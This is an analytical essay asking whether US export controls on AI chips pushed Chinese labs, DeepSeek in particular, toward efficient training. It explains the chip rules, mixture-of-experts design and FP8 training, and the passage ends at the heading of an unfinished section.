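# Whether compute scarcity drove Chinese AI labs toward more efficient training methods

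## What was scarce, and how to tell whether scarcity was the cause

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that it said cost about $5.6 million to train. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) noted that this figure upset assumptions about what advanced AI has to cost. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By then the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years, and commentators soon connected the restrictions with DeepSeek's models. Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." On this account, engineers who could not buy enough chips had to find less expensive ways to train a good model,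 while American engineers with plenty of chips felt less pressure to economize. Investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The shares mostly recovered. The Cipher Brief was still making the claim about scarcity three years after the first controls.

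The claim that compute scarcity drove Chinese labs toward more efficient training is about where those methods came from. Whether export controls held China back is a separate question, since a lab can learn to train more efficiently and still do worse than it would have with more chips.

### What a model needs from its chips

A language model is a very large calculation that uses adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, software runs the model on trillions of tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

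Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six counts the operations per active parameter for each training token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the model processes the token. About four more are needed to work backward through the model and find out how each parameter should change. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. A conventional model uses all its parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model uses a small share, because it splits its layers into many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. A run with 30 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text,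 but it is good enough for comparing runs.

Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information the token contributes. Recomputing the keys and values for the whole text at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the software keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache. The model rereads this cache each time it produces a new token.

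A chip's performance depends on its memory bandwidth and interconnect speed as well as its arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, often limits inference, because producing one token can mean rereading a large cache and many billions of parameters while doing relatively little arithmetic. Interconnect speed matters when one model runs across many chips, as in any large training run, because the chips constantly exchange partial results and slow links leave them idle. US rules have restricted different aspects of chip performance at different times.

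### The chip rules in date order

The October 2022 export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a performance score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches that score. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, does 312 trillion and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it fell just inside the rule. The newer H100 fell far inside it.

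The export controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so lowering one was enough to escape them. American officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that did this. But Nvidia builds its chips with fuses that let it switch off defective parts after manufacture, and industry sources told CSIS that the company blew fuses on A100s to slow their links, then sold them in China as the A800. The H800, an H100 with slower links, required minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. That year, Nvidia's sales to China passed $9 billion, including chips with little use in AI. The A800 and H800 were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

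The October 2023 revision closed the gap by dropping the interconnect condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that performance alone would bring a chip under control, and added a second measure, performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the thresholds for data-center chips. A chip needed a full license at a score of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density reached 5.92 per square millimeter, and a lighter notification procedure covered a band below that. The H800 was far above the full-license threshold. Nvidia responded with new designs that SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, described as "perfectly straddling the line". One of these, the H20, had a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under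 the 2,400 and 3.2 at which even the lighter procedure would have applied.

Memory was restricted next, when the December 2024 rules barred sales to China of HBM2E and later generations of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rules targeted HBM2E because Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was still using HBM2E from Samsung, and Chinese manufacturers had not mastered making it.

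In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license, which stopped sales. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put that into effect in January by moving such chips to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the new ceiling was a score of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. Covington (2026), another law firm, lists conditions that included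 laboratory testing in the United States, alongside a 25 percent duty on importing the chips into the country. Asia Society calls the whole sequence a significant loosening.

Few chips followed at first, mainly because Beijing blocked purchases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China because the central government had not let companies buy them (quoted in Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, and James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that limited quantities arrived in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25 and then stopped shipping. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting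 Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters account carried by The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Meanwhile, Washington tightened Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centers, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported in November. Some of the scarcity in 2026 therefore came from China's own policy rather than from US export controls.

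### Worse chips, fewer chips, less money

For the models that started the argument, the H800 and the H20 matter most. The two chips are deficient in opposite ways.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
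| Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |

These figures are for the versions used in large AI servers, and the last row gives the speed of the links between chips inside one server. NVIDIA's datasheet lists arithmetic speeds for the H100 that are twice as high, but those assume a technique for skipping zeros that ordinary training does not use. CSIS's guide to the rules gives 300 gigabytes per second for the H800's links, but the usual figure, which DeepSeek's own engineers use, is 400.

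Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, a normal rate in practice, would finish the 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP run described above in about five days. Ten thousand H20s would need about five weeks. Ten thousand H800s could match the H100s if engineers kept the slow links from delaying the run. In inference, however, the H20 can match or beat the H100 when memory is the bottleneck, because it reads its memory faster.

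Scarcity can mean too few chips as well as worse ones, and the numbers on quantity are less certain. China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, against an expected 200,000 from Huawei in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). CSIS relays an industry estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation: 10,000 H100s (which no one could legally sell to China), 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The largest American cluster at the time had 200,000 H100s. But DeepSeek started with more chips than most Chinese companies. High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any controls, and only four other companies in China had as many.

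The shortage was also clearer in serving users than in training. After R1 came out, DeepSeek suffered outages and had to halt new sign-ups. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of chips is the more likely reason. However, AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been unused, many of them in badly run data centers owned by state firms. Engineers at each lab choose its methods, so the relevant shortage is the lab's own, which can differ from the national one.

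Some labs may have been short of money rather than chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and named the chip bans as the problem. This is some evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips specifically, but Liang had a hedge fund behind him, and other Chinese startups may not have had enough money. University groups and small companies outside China are short of money too. If they develop the same efficient training methods, the export controls explain less of what Chinese labs did.

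Chips were also scarce in the United States. Nvidia could not meet demand, and OpenAI had to ration access to GPT-4.5 in early 2025 because it was short of chips. The difference in chip supply between Chinese and American labs, on which the Brookings argument relies, was therefore one of degree.

### Three claims under one slogan

"Scarcity drove efficiency" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often defend one and attack another.

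The boldest claim is that export controls caused inventions that would not otherwise exist. Brookings comes close to this when it describes new training approaches in China as "a direct result" of the controls and says that Chinese engineers were innovating in ways their American counterparts were not. To support the claim, someone has to identify a method that labs with ample compute had not found and were not about to find.

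A more modest claim is that the controls redirected effort toward ideas that already existed or would have come along anyway, so Chinese labs worked on them harder and put them into large models sooner. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) makes roughly this argument, saying that outside constraints encouraged innovation in areas that "better-resourced market players neglected".

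CSIS argues at length that the controls added little to the cost pressure every lab already felt. All the leading firms were pursuing efficiency, DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend, and High-Flyer was already obsessed with efficient computing before the controls, because a few billionths of a second are worth money in high-speed trading. But CSIS also acknowledges that DeepSeek favored the kinds of efficiency that suit the H800, as the redirection claim holds. Both positions can be true if the controls changed which savings DeepSeek pursued but had little effect on its desire to save.

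The last two versions differ on how a lab with plenty of chips behaves. Dario Amodei, who runs the American lab Anthropic, says that companies put their efficiency gains back into training smarter models. If so, a lab with plenty of chips still has reason to seek efficiency, because a method that halves the cost of training is worth more to the owner of 200,000 chips than to the owner of 10,000. But the larger lab can often get the same improvement by ordering more chips, and its researchers have other work to do. A lab that cannot order more has to find more efficient methods. Both points are sound, and reasoning about incentives cannot show which one mattered more, so the evidence has to come from the methods themselves.

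### Four tests

If a method predates the first chip controls of October 2022, the controls did not cause its invention. They may still have caused its adoption, since plenty of ideas in machine learning lie unused for years until someone has a reason to make them work at scale. A later date proves much less. ChatGPT appeared within two months of the controls and set off a rush of research and spending everywhere, so almost anything new in language models since then also came after the controls.

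One test is spread, meaning whether labs that could buy any chip they liked also used the method. If they came to it independently, scarcity like China's was not necessary for its development. This is hard to determine, partly because DeepSeek published its methods in detail and American firms began adopting them, so American use after 2024 may be copying. American labs also publish far less. According to CSIS, US firms had already discovered some of DeepSeek's innovations without disclosing them, while other DeepSeek innovations were new. A method can therefore look uniquely Chinese because only the Chinese lab wrote it up. Dated publications and models with downloadable weights are safer evidence because outsiders can inspect them.

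The test that best separates the effect of export controls from ordinary thrift is whether a lab's methods save the specific resource its chips lacked. General cost pressure gives a lab reason to save on whatever is expensive, but no special reason to reduce traffic between chips. Working with H800s does, because their interconnect is limited. The analyst Ben Thompson used this reasoning to argue that DeepSeek had told the truth about its hardware, because many of V3's design choices make most sense for a lab with limited interconnect. The dates of the rules make the test more precise, because a lab buying H20s from 2024 onward had good links and fast memory but was short of arithmetic, so it had reason to economize on arithmetic instead. The test is weak for methods that save a little of everything, since they suit any shortage, including a shortage of money. Even a close match shows only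 that engineers adapted to the chips they had, as competent engineers do anywhere, and not how much of the total saving came from that adaptation.

If scarcity drove labs toward more efficient training methods, the labs with the least compute should push those methods furthest, and a lab that gets more chips should ease off. Comparisons between Chinese labs are useful because the labs share a government and a labor market. Small Western labs are also a useful comparison because they were short of compute but not subject to US export controls. But labs also differ in talent and business model, and DeepSeek's background in trading infrastructure could produce the same pattern without the controls. Labs' compute is also uncertain. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it has, and a lab has good reason not to disclose smuggled ones.

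The tests bear on different versions of the claim. A method from 2017 that Google also uses can still support the claim that scarcity redirected Chinese labs' work, if they took the method further and the chips they had explain why. The claim that scarcity led them to invent a method needs much stronger evidence. The method must have appeared late, have no independent use elsewhere, and closely match a restricted part of the chip. If a method is old, common and equally useful on any hardware, and labs use it to the same extent whatever their supply of chips, ordinary cost pressure is enough to explain its use.

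## Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. This saves more computation than any other part of its design, so it is a reasonable place to start looking for effects of the chip shortage.

### How a router picks experts

Each layer of a language model applies attention, then a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In a conventional, or "dense", model, the feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small router that selects which experts process each token.

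Inside the layer a token is a list of numbers, u, which is 7,168 numbers long in V3. The router keeps a list of the same length for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. It keeps the K experts with the highest scores and divides each of those scores by their sum, which gives weights g that add up to one. Those K experts process the token, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the original list:

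output = u + Σ gᵢ × Expertᵢ(u), summed over the K chosen experts

If four experts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and K is 2, the first two get weights of 0.57 and 0.43 and the other two are not used. Training adjusts the router's lists along with the model's other parameters, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

DeepSeek (2024) put 256 such experts in each of V3's 58 mixture-of-experts layers, set K to 8, and added one more expert that processes every token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 44 million parameters in each expert and about 11.5 billion in a whole layer. The experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 9 of the 257 experts in each layer, or about 23 billion parameters across all layers. Attention accounts for most of the other 14 billion active parameters, because every token uses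 all of the attention parameters.

### Keeping the experts busy

Without a balancing mechanism, a router sends most tokens to a few experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017), which brought the mixture-of-experts method into language models, observed that this imbalance reinforces itself. The experts that receive more tokens get more training and improve faster, so the router sends them even more. The rarely used experts take up memory but contribute little. Imbalance also slows computation, because large models keep their experts on different chips, and all the chips have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

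Google's researchers dealt with this by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. In the version that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) used in *Switch Transformers*, it is

penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength (they used 0.01). With four experts and an even spread, everything after α comes to 1. If all tokens go to one expert with full confidence, it comes to 4. Google's models also capped the number of tokens an expert could take in a batch, and tokens over the cap skipped the layer.

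The penalty pushes the router to use the experts evenly, whether or not those are good choices. At Alibaba, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained the same model with and without the penalty in *M6-T* and got slightly better predictions without it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), most of them at DeepSeek, proposed an alternative in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. Their router adds a bias to each expert's score when it ranks the experts, but leaves the bias out of the weights it applies to their outputs. After each batch, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed step and raises the bias of every underused one.

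In a test model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72 percent more tokens than average under the penalty and 4 percent more under the new scheme. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was almost the same, at 9.56 with the penalty and 9.50 with the new scheme. The scheme therefore helps mainly by reducing the time chips spend waiting. V3 uses it with a very weak penalty as a backstop, and skipped no tokens during training. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still treats the penalty as a standard remedy and presents the bias as the way to avoid its side effects.

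### Smaller experts and shared ones

DeepSeek also changed the experts themselves. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each has to cover unrelated material. They split each expert into smaller ones and had the router choose proportionally more of them. Choosing 8 out of 64 quarter-sized experts takes the same amount of computation as choosing 2 out of 16 full-sized ones, but allows about 4.4 billion combinations instead of 120.

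Dai and colleagues also set aside shared experts that process every token, so that the other experts don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. When they switched off the shared expert in a trained model and let the router pick one additional ordinary expert instead, the prediction error rose from 1.808 to 2.414. The trained model clearly depended on its shared expert, although a model trained without one would not do nearly so badly. They credit the prototype to *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a Microsoft paper that had used shared experts for engineering reasons.

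The DeepSeek team compared its design with others by training small models on the same 100 billion tokens. The other designs included a dense model and two from Google: Switch, which sends each token to one expert, and GShard (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which sends each token to two. The team measured each model's loss, which is its prediction error on a standard collection of text, and tested it on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz.

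| | Dense | Switch | GShard | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trillion FLOP per 2,000 tokens | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Loss (lower is better) | 2.060 | 1.881 | 1.867 | 1.808 |
| TriviaQA (percent correct) | 4.9 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 16.6 |

At equal compute, Switch beat the dense model by a wide margin, and DeepSeekMoE beat GShard by a smaller one. To match DeepSeekMoE's loss, GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large and about 35 percent more arithmetic. The gap was wider in models of around 140 billion parameters, where GShard's loss was 1.961 and DeepSeekMoE's was 1.876 for almost the same compute. DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself, and a lab may well tune its own design more carefully than a rival's. Even so, most of the gain over dense models at the small scale came from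 an idea that Google had already published.

### How much V3 really saved

The rule of thumb for training compute gives, for V3,

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with all 671 billion parameters active would need about 6.0 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, 18 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. V3's main training run took 2.66 million H800-hours, or 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. At the same rate, the dense model would have occupied those chips for more than two and a half years.

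But the dense model would very probably have been better than V3, because every token would have used every parameter. A fairer comparison divides the compute needed to train a dense model that matches V3 by the compute used to train V3. Researchers call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

DeepSeek's earlier experiments suggest that the compute saving is well below a factor of 18. A DeepSeekMoE model with 145 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, did about as well as a dense 67-billion-parameter model on 28.5 percent of the compute. Its ratio of total to active parameters was 6.5, but it reduced compute by a factor of only 3.5. A version with half as many active experts had a ratio of 11.7 and a saving of 5.5, and a smaller model with 16 billion parameters had a ratio of 5.9 and a saving of 2.5. In all three cases, the saving was roughly half the ratio.

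Even these figures may overstate the efficiency gain. The large models were trained on only 245 billion tokens. For the dense model, that is fewer than four tokens per parameter, well below the usual recommendation of about twenty. A smaller dense model trained for longer could probably have reached the same quality with less compute. The 145-billion-parameter model also scored lower than the dense model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 39.4 against 45.1. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in their smaller model and attributed it to that model's small attention layers.

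In DeepSeekMoE's small-scale tests, however, the model almost matched a dense model with the same number of expert parameters, which might suggest that leaving some of them inactive did not reduce quality. But the dense model had an unusual design, with feed-forward networks 16 times the standard size, and an engineer with that much compute would have used it better.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) broke down a decade of efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. For mixture-of-experts, they used an estimate from the literature of a twofold gain. Their analysis stopped at 2023, before most of the very sparse models, so that estimate is probably too low for V3. Taking half of V3's ratio of total to active parameters would give a ninefold gain, though none of these experiments tested a model as sparse as V3. The true figure is probably in between.

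Reducing a model's arithmetic also does not reduce its training time in proportion. Shazeer and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with the best earlier model, which was dense. The one that used the least arithmetic did 6 percent as much per word as the dense model and predicted text slightly better. It trained in 15 hours on 16 chips, while the dense model took 59 hours on 32, so it used 13 percent of the chip time. Its chips therefore did less arithmetic per second than the dense model's.

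### Before the controls

Mixtures of experts date from 1991. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built models with up to 137 billion parameters, some of them far sparser than DeepSeek's V3. One had 4.3 billion parameters but performed only 8.9 million multiplications and additions per word. Although Google had about as much computing power as anyone, the researchers gave scarcity as their motive, writing that advances in computing power "fall short of meeting such demand."

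GShard followed in 2020, with a 600-billion-parameter translation model that trained in four days on 2,048 of Google's own TPU chips. Google's best dense translation model had 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks to train on the same number of chips, and translated less well. In January 2021, Fedus and colleagues reported that Switch models trained up to seven times as fast as dense ones with the same compute. Their stated aim was greater computational efficiency, and they scaled the design past a trillion parameters. Microsoft was also building mixture-of-experts software, and used it to train a 10-billion-parameter multilingual model in a fifth of the usual time.

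Chinese labs soon followed. Alibaba's *M6*, published in March 2021, describes a 100-billion-parameter version that ran on 128 A100s. It nearly matched a dense 10-billion-parameter model that had trained for twice as long. In May, Yang and colleagues trained a model with more than a trillion parameters on 480 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and noted that Google had used 2,048 TPU cores. They wrote that dense models were hard to train with limited computational resources.

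In October 2021, Lin, Yang and colleagues reported in *M6-10T* that they had trained a model with 10 trillion parameters on 512 V100s in about ten days. They gave limited resources, cost and carbon emissions as their reasons. To save memory, they first trained a single layer's parameters and reused them in every layer, then let each layer's copy change independently. They also moved some parameters from the chips' memory to the host computers' memory. The model received little training for its size. Even at full rated speed, 512 V100s could perform only about 5.5 × 10^22 operations in ten days, a sixtieth of what V3 used.

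The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June 2021. It relied on FastMoE, software that He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), at the academy and Tsinghua University, had described in *FastMoE* that March. They wrote this open system for ordinary Nvidia chips because the only existing one that could train mixture-of-experts models at scale depended on Google's own chips and software.

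Some of the same researchers later took leading roles at labs that figure in the argument about scarcity. Zhilin Yang, who worked on FastMoE, founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Junyang Lin, who worked on M6, later led Alibaba's Qwen models.

Alibaba's researchers felt short of chips more than a year before the first US export controls on AI chips, and were already using mixture-of-experts models to cope. No US rule stopped Alibaba from buying more A100s in 2021, so it could presumably have fixed the shortage by spending more.

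### Who uses it now

Mistral, a French startup, released its mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in December 2023, a month before DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE. In February 2024 Google said that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture-of-experts model, without giving its size. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, but SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that it used the same approach. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, its first large language models with downloadable weights since 2019.

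Models with published sizes can be compared directly. The newest model in the table is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek (2026) built it on the same DeepSeekMoE design as V3 and added a new attention system.

| Model | Lab and release | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral, December 2023 | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
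| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, April 2025 | 400 | 17 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, April 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |

The two sparsest models are Chinese, but the two American models are close behind, and both are sparser than V3. Alibaba's model is less sparse than either American one. Models everywhere have become sparser over time, and release date explains more of the variation in the table than nationality does.

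Meta and OpenAI published their models after V3 and may have learned from it, but they did not simply copy its design. Meta's Maverick sends each token to one shared expert and one other, which makes it closer to Switch with a shared expert added than to V3, which sends each token to eight small experts besides the shared one. OpenAI's gpt-oss has no shared expert. Google had little need for DeepSeek's example, since its own researchers had been publishing on the method since 2017.

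Meta's earlier choice of a dense model is better evidence for the scarcity argument. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 H100s. Training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times what DeepSeek used for V3 five months later, and V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests. Meta said it had avoided mixture-of-experts to keep training stable. It had enough chips to use a simpler design that needed more compute, and DeepSeek probably did not. But Google had at least as much compute as Meta and still chose mixture-of-experts.

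### What the method costs in memory and traffic

Mixture-of-experts saves arithmetic but uses more memory. At 16 bits per parameter, each expert layer in V3 takes up 21 gigabytes and the whole model takes up 1.3 terabytes, not counting the working data needed for training. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so V3's parameters alone would fill 17 of them, while those of a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one.

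Mixture-of-experts models also require a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In each of 58 layers, a token's 7,168 numbers must be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must be sent back. The backward pass of each training step repeats the exchange. DeepSeek estimated that communication would take about as long as computation, so its engineers made the two overlap. In 2021, He and colleagues had run into the same problem when they moved from one V100 to two in separate machines and throughput fell by half.

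Mixture-of-experts is an odd choice for the H800 because it sends a lot of data between chips, and the H800's links are slow. A design with plenty of arithmetic and little traffic would suit the chip better. Smaller experts add to this traffic, since each token can have more destinations. DeepSeek had to limit each token in V3 to four servers, a restriction it removed in V4.

DeepSeek's choice of a mixture-of-experts model makes more sense if the company was limited by the number of chips it could get. A lab with a fixed number of H800s has a fixed amount of computing power, and mixture-of-experts produces a better model with it, provided that engineers can manage the communication between chips. The method would suit the H20 even better, because that chip has less computing power, but DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

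The mixture-of-experts method is also not especially well suited to small operators. When DeepSeek served V3 to users, it generated text on groups of at least 320 H800 chips, with one expert per layer on each chip. This arrangement works well for a company with many users and enough chips to spread the experts out.

### What the four tests say

US export controls did not lead to the invention of mixture-of-experts models, since Google had developed the method by 2017. Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had also each used it to build models with more than a trillion parameters before the controls began in October 2022. Its spread also suggests that labs did not need chip restrictions to adopt it, since Google and Mistral could buy chips freely and used the method before DeepSeek-V3 could have influenced them.

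The small experts and the bias-based balancing are harder to dismiss, because DeepSeek published both after the controls began. Both were improvements, and V4 still uses them. But they get more out of any chip, so a lab with 100,000 H100s would want them just as much. Neither looks like a response to the H800, and the small experts add to the traffic between chips, which the H800 handled badly.

Scarcity may still have made Chinese labs adopt the method sooner or push it further. The contrast between V3 and Llama 3.1 supports this, as does the method's general suitability for labs short of chips. Comparing how sparse the models are adds little support, because the American models of 2025 are about as sparse as the Chinese ones and Alibaba's is less sparse than OpenAI's. Alibaba was also using the method to stretch a limited supply of chips in 2021, when it could still buy Nvidia's best chips.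 Ordinary cost pressure is enough to explain why Chinese labs use mixture-of-experts, and export controls at most strengthened a reason they already had.

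## Low-precision training

Mixture-of-experts reduces the number of operations per token. Low-precision training speeds up each operation by using numbers with fewer bits. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, when most labs still used 16-bit ones.

### Range and precision

Computers store the numbers in a language model in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, and the rest, called the mantissa, hold a fraction:

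value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

More exponent bits give a format a wider range, from very small numbers to very large ones. More mantissa bits give it more precision, because neighboring values lie closer together. For example, 2.7 is 1.35 × 2^1. A format with three mantissa bits can store the fraction only in eighths, so 1.35 is rounded to 1.375 and 2.7 becomes 2.75. With one mantissa bit, the fraction can only be zero or a half, so 2.7 becomes 3.

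| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | 2.7 becomes | Largest value | Smallest value above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 8 | 7 | 2.703 | about 3 × 10^38 | about 10^-40 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 | 2.75 | 448 | 0.002 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 57,344 | 0.000015 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

Language models are usually trained in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues defined two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022). They recommended E4M3 for parameters and for activations, which are the intermediate results a model computes for each token. They recommended E5M2 for gradients, which measure how much the prediction error would change if a given number in the model changed slightly.

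Gradients need the extra range because they are often tiny. In E4M3, anything below about 0.001 rounds to zero. A gradient of 0.000001 would disappear, and training would stop adjusting the parameter it belongs to. Engineers avoid this by multiplying a group of numbers by a scaling factor before rounding them, then dividing by the same factor. They usually choose the factor that brings the largest number in the group up to the format's maximum, which is 448 for E4M3. If the largest gradient is 0.001, the factor is 448,000. The gradient of 0.000001 becomes 0.448, which rounds to 0.4375, and dividing by the factor gives 0.00000098. But if the group also contains a gradient of 1, the factor can be only 448, and the small gradient rounds to zero again.

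### How DeepSeek trained V3 in 8 bits

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each layer multiplies activations by parameters in the forward pass, and gradients by parameters and by activations in the backward pass. DeepSeek ran all three multiplications in FP8. It kept 16 or 32 bits for operations that are sensitive to rounding or take little time, including the expert router, the attention calculation, and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

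DeepSeek also kept a 32-bit master copy of every parameter, because one training step may change a parameter by far less than the gap between neighboring 8-bit values. Repeated increases of 0.01 would never change a parameter stored in E4M3 as 2.75, because the next value is 3 and each result would round back to 2.75.

Earlier FP8 software generally used one scaling factor for a whole table. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each run of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. A token's 7,168 activations therefore have 56 factors, and an outlier can reduce the precision of only the 127 others in its group. These small groups let DeepSeek use E4M3 everywhere, which gave gradients an extra bit of precision. When DeepSeek tried using one factor per 128-by-128 block of gradients, training failed on a test model with 16 billion parameters.

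The H800 also made low-precision training harder because it keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, and each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of them. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. Its engineers moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products and applied the scaling factors at the same point. This adds little time because the chip can work on another multiplication meanwhile. The H100 has the same flaw because the two chips share a design.

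DeepSeek tested the recipe by training two models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with 230 billion parameters on about 0.9 trillion tokens. In both cases, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss. For comparison, DeepSeekMoE's advantage over GShard in the small-scale tests was about 3 percent.

V3 has about three times as many parameters as the larger test model and trained on 16 times as many tokens, and DeepSeek reported no 16-bit version of it. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), in a version revised after V3 came out, called for rigorous checks that new FP8 methods match BF16 on models and tasks other than those their designers used. V3's results show that the recipe can produce a very good model, but they don't show exactly how much performance the model lost to rounding.

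### What it saved

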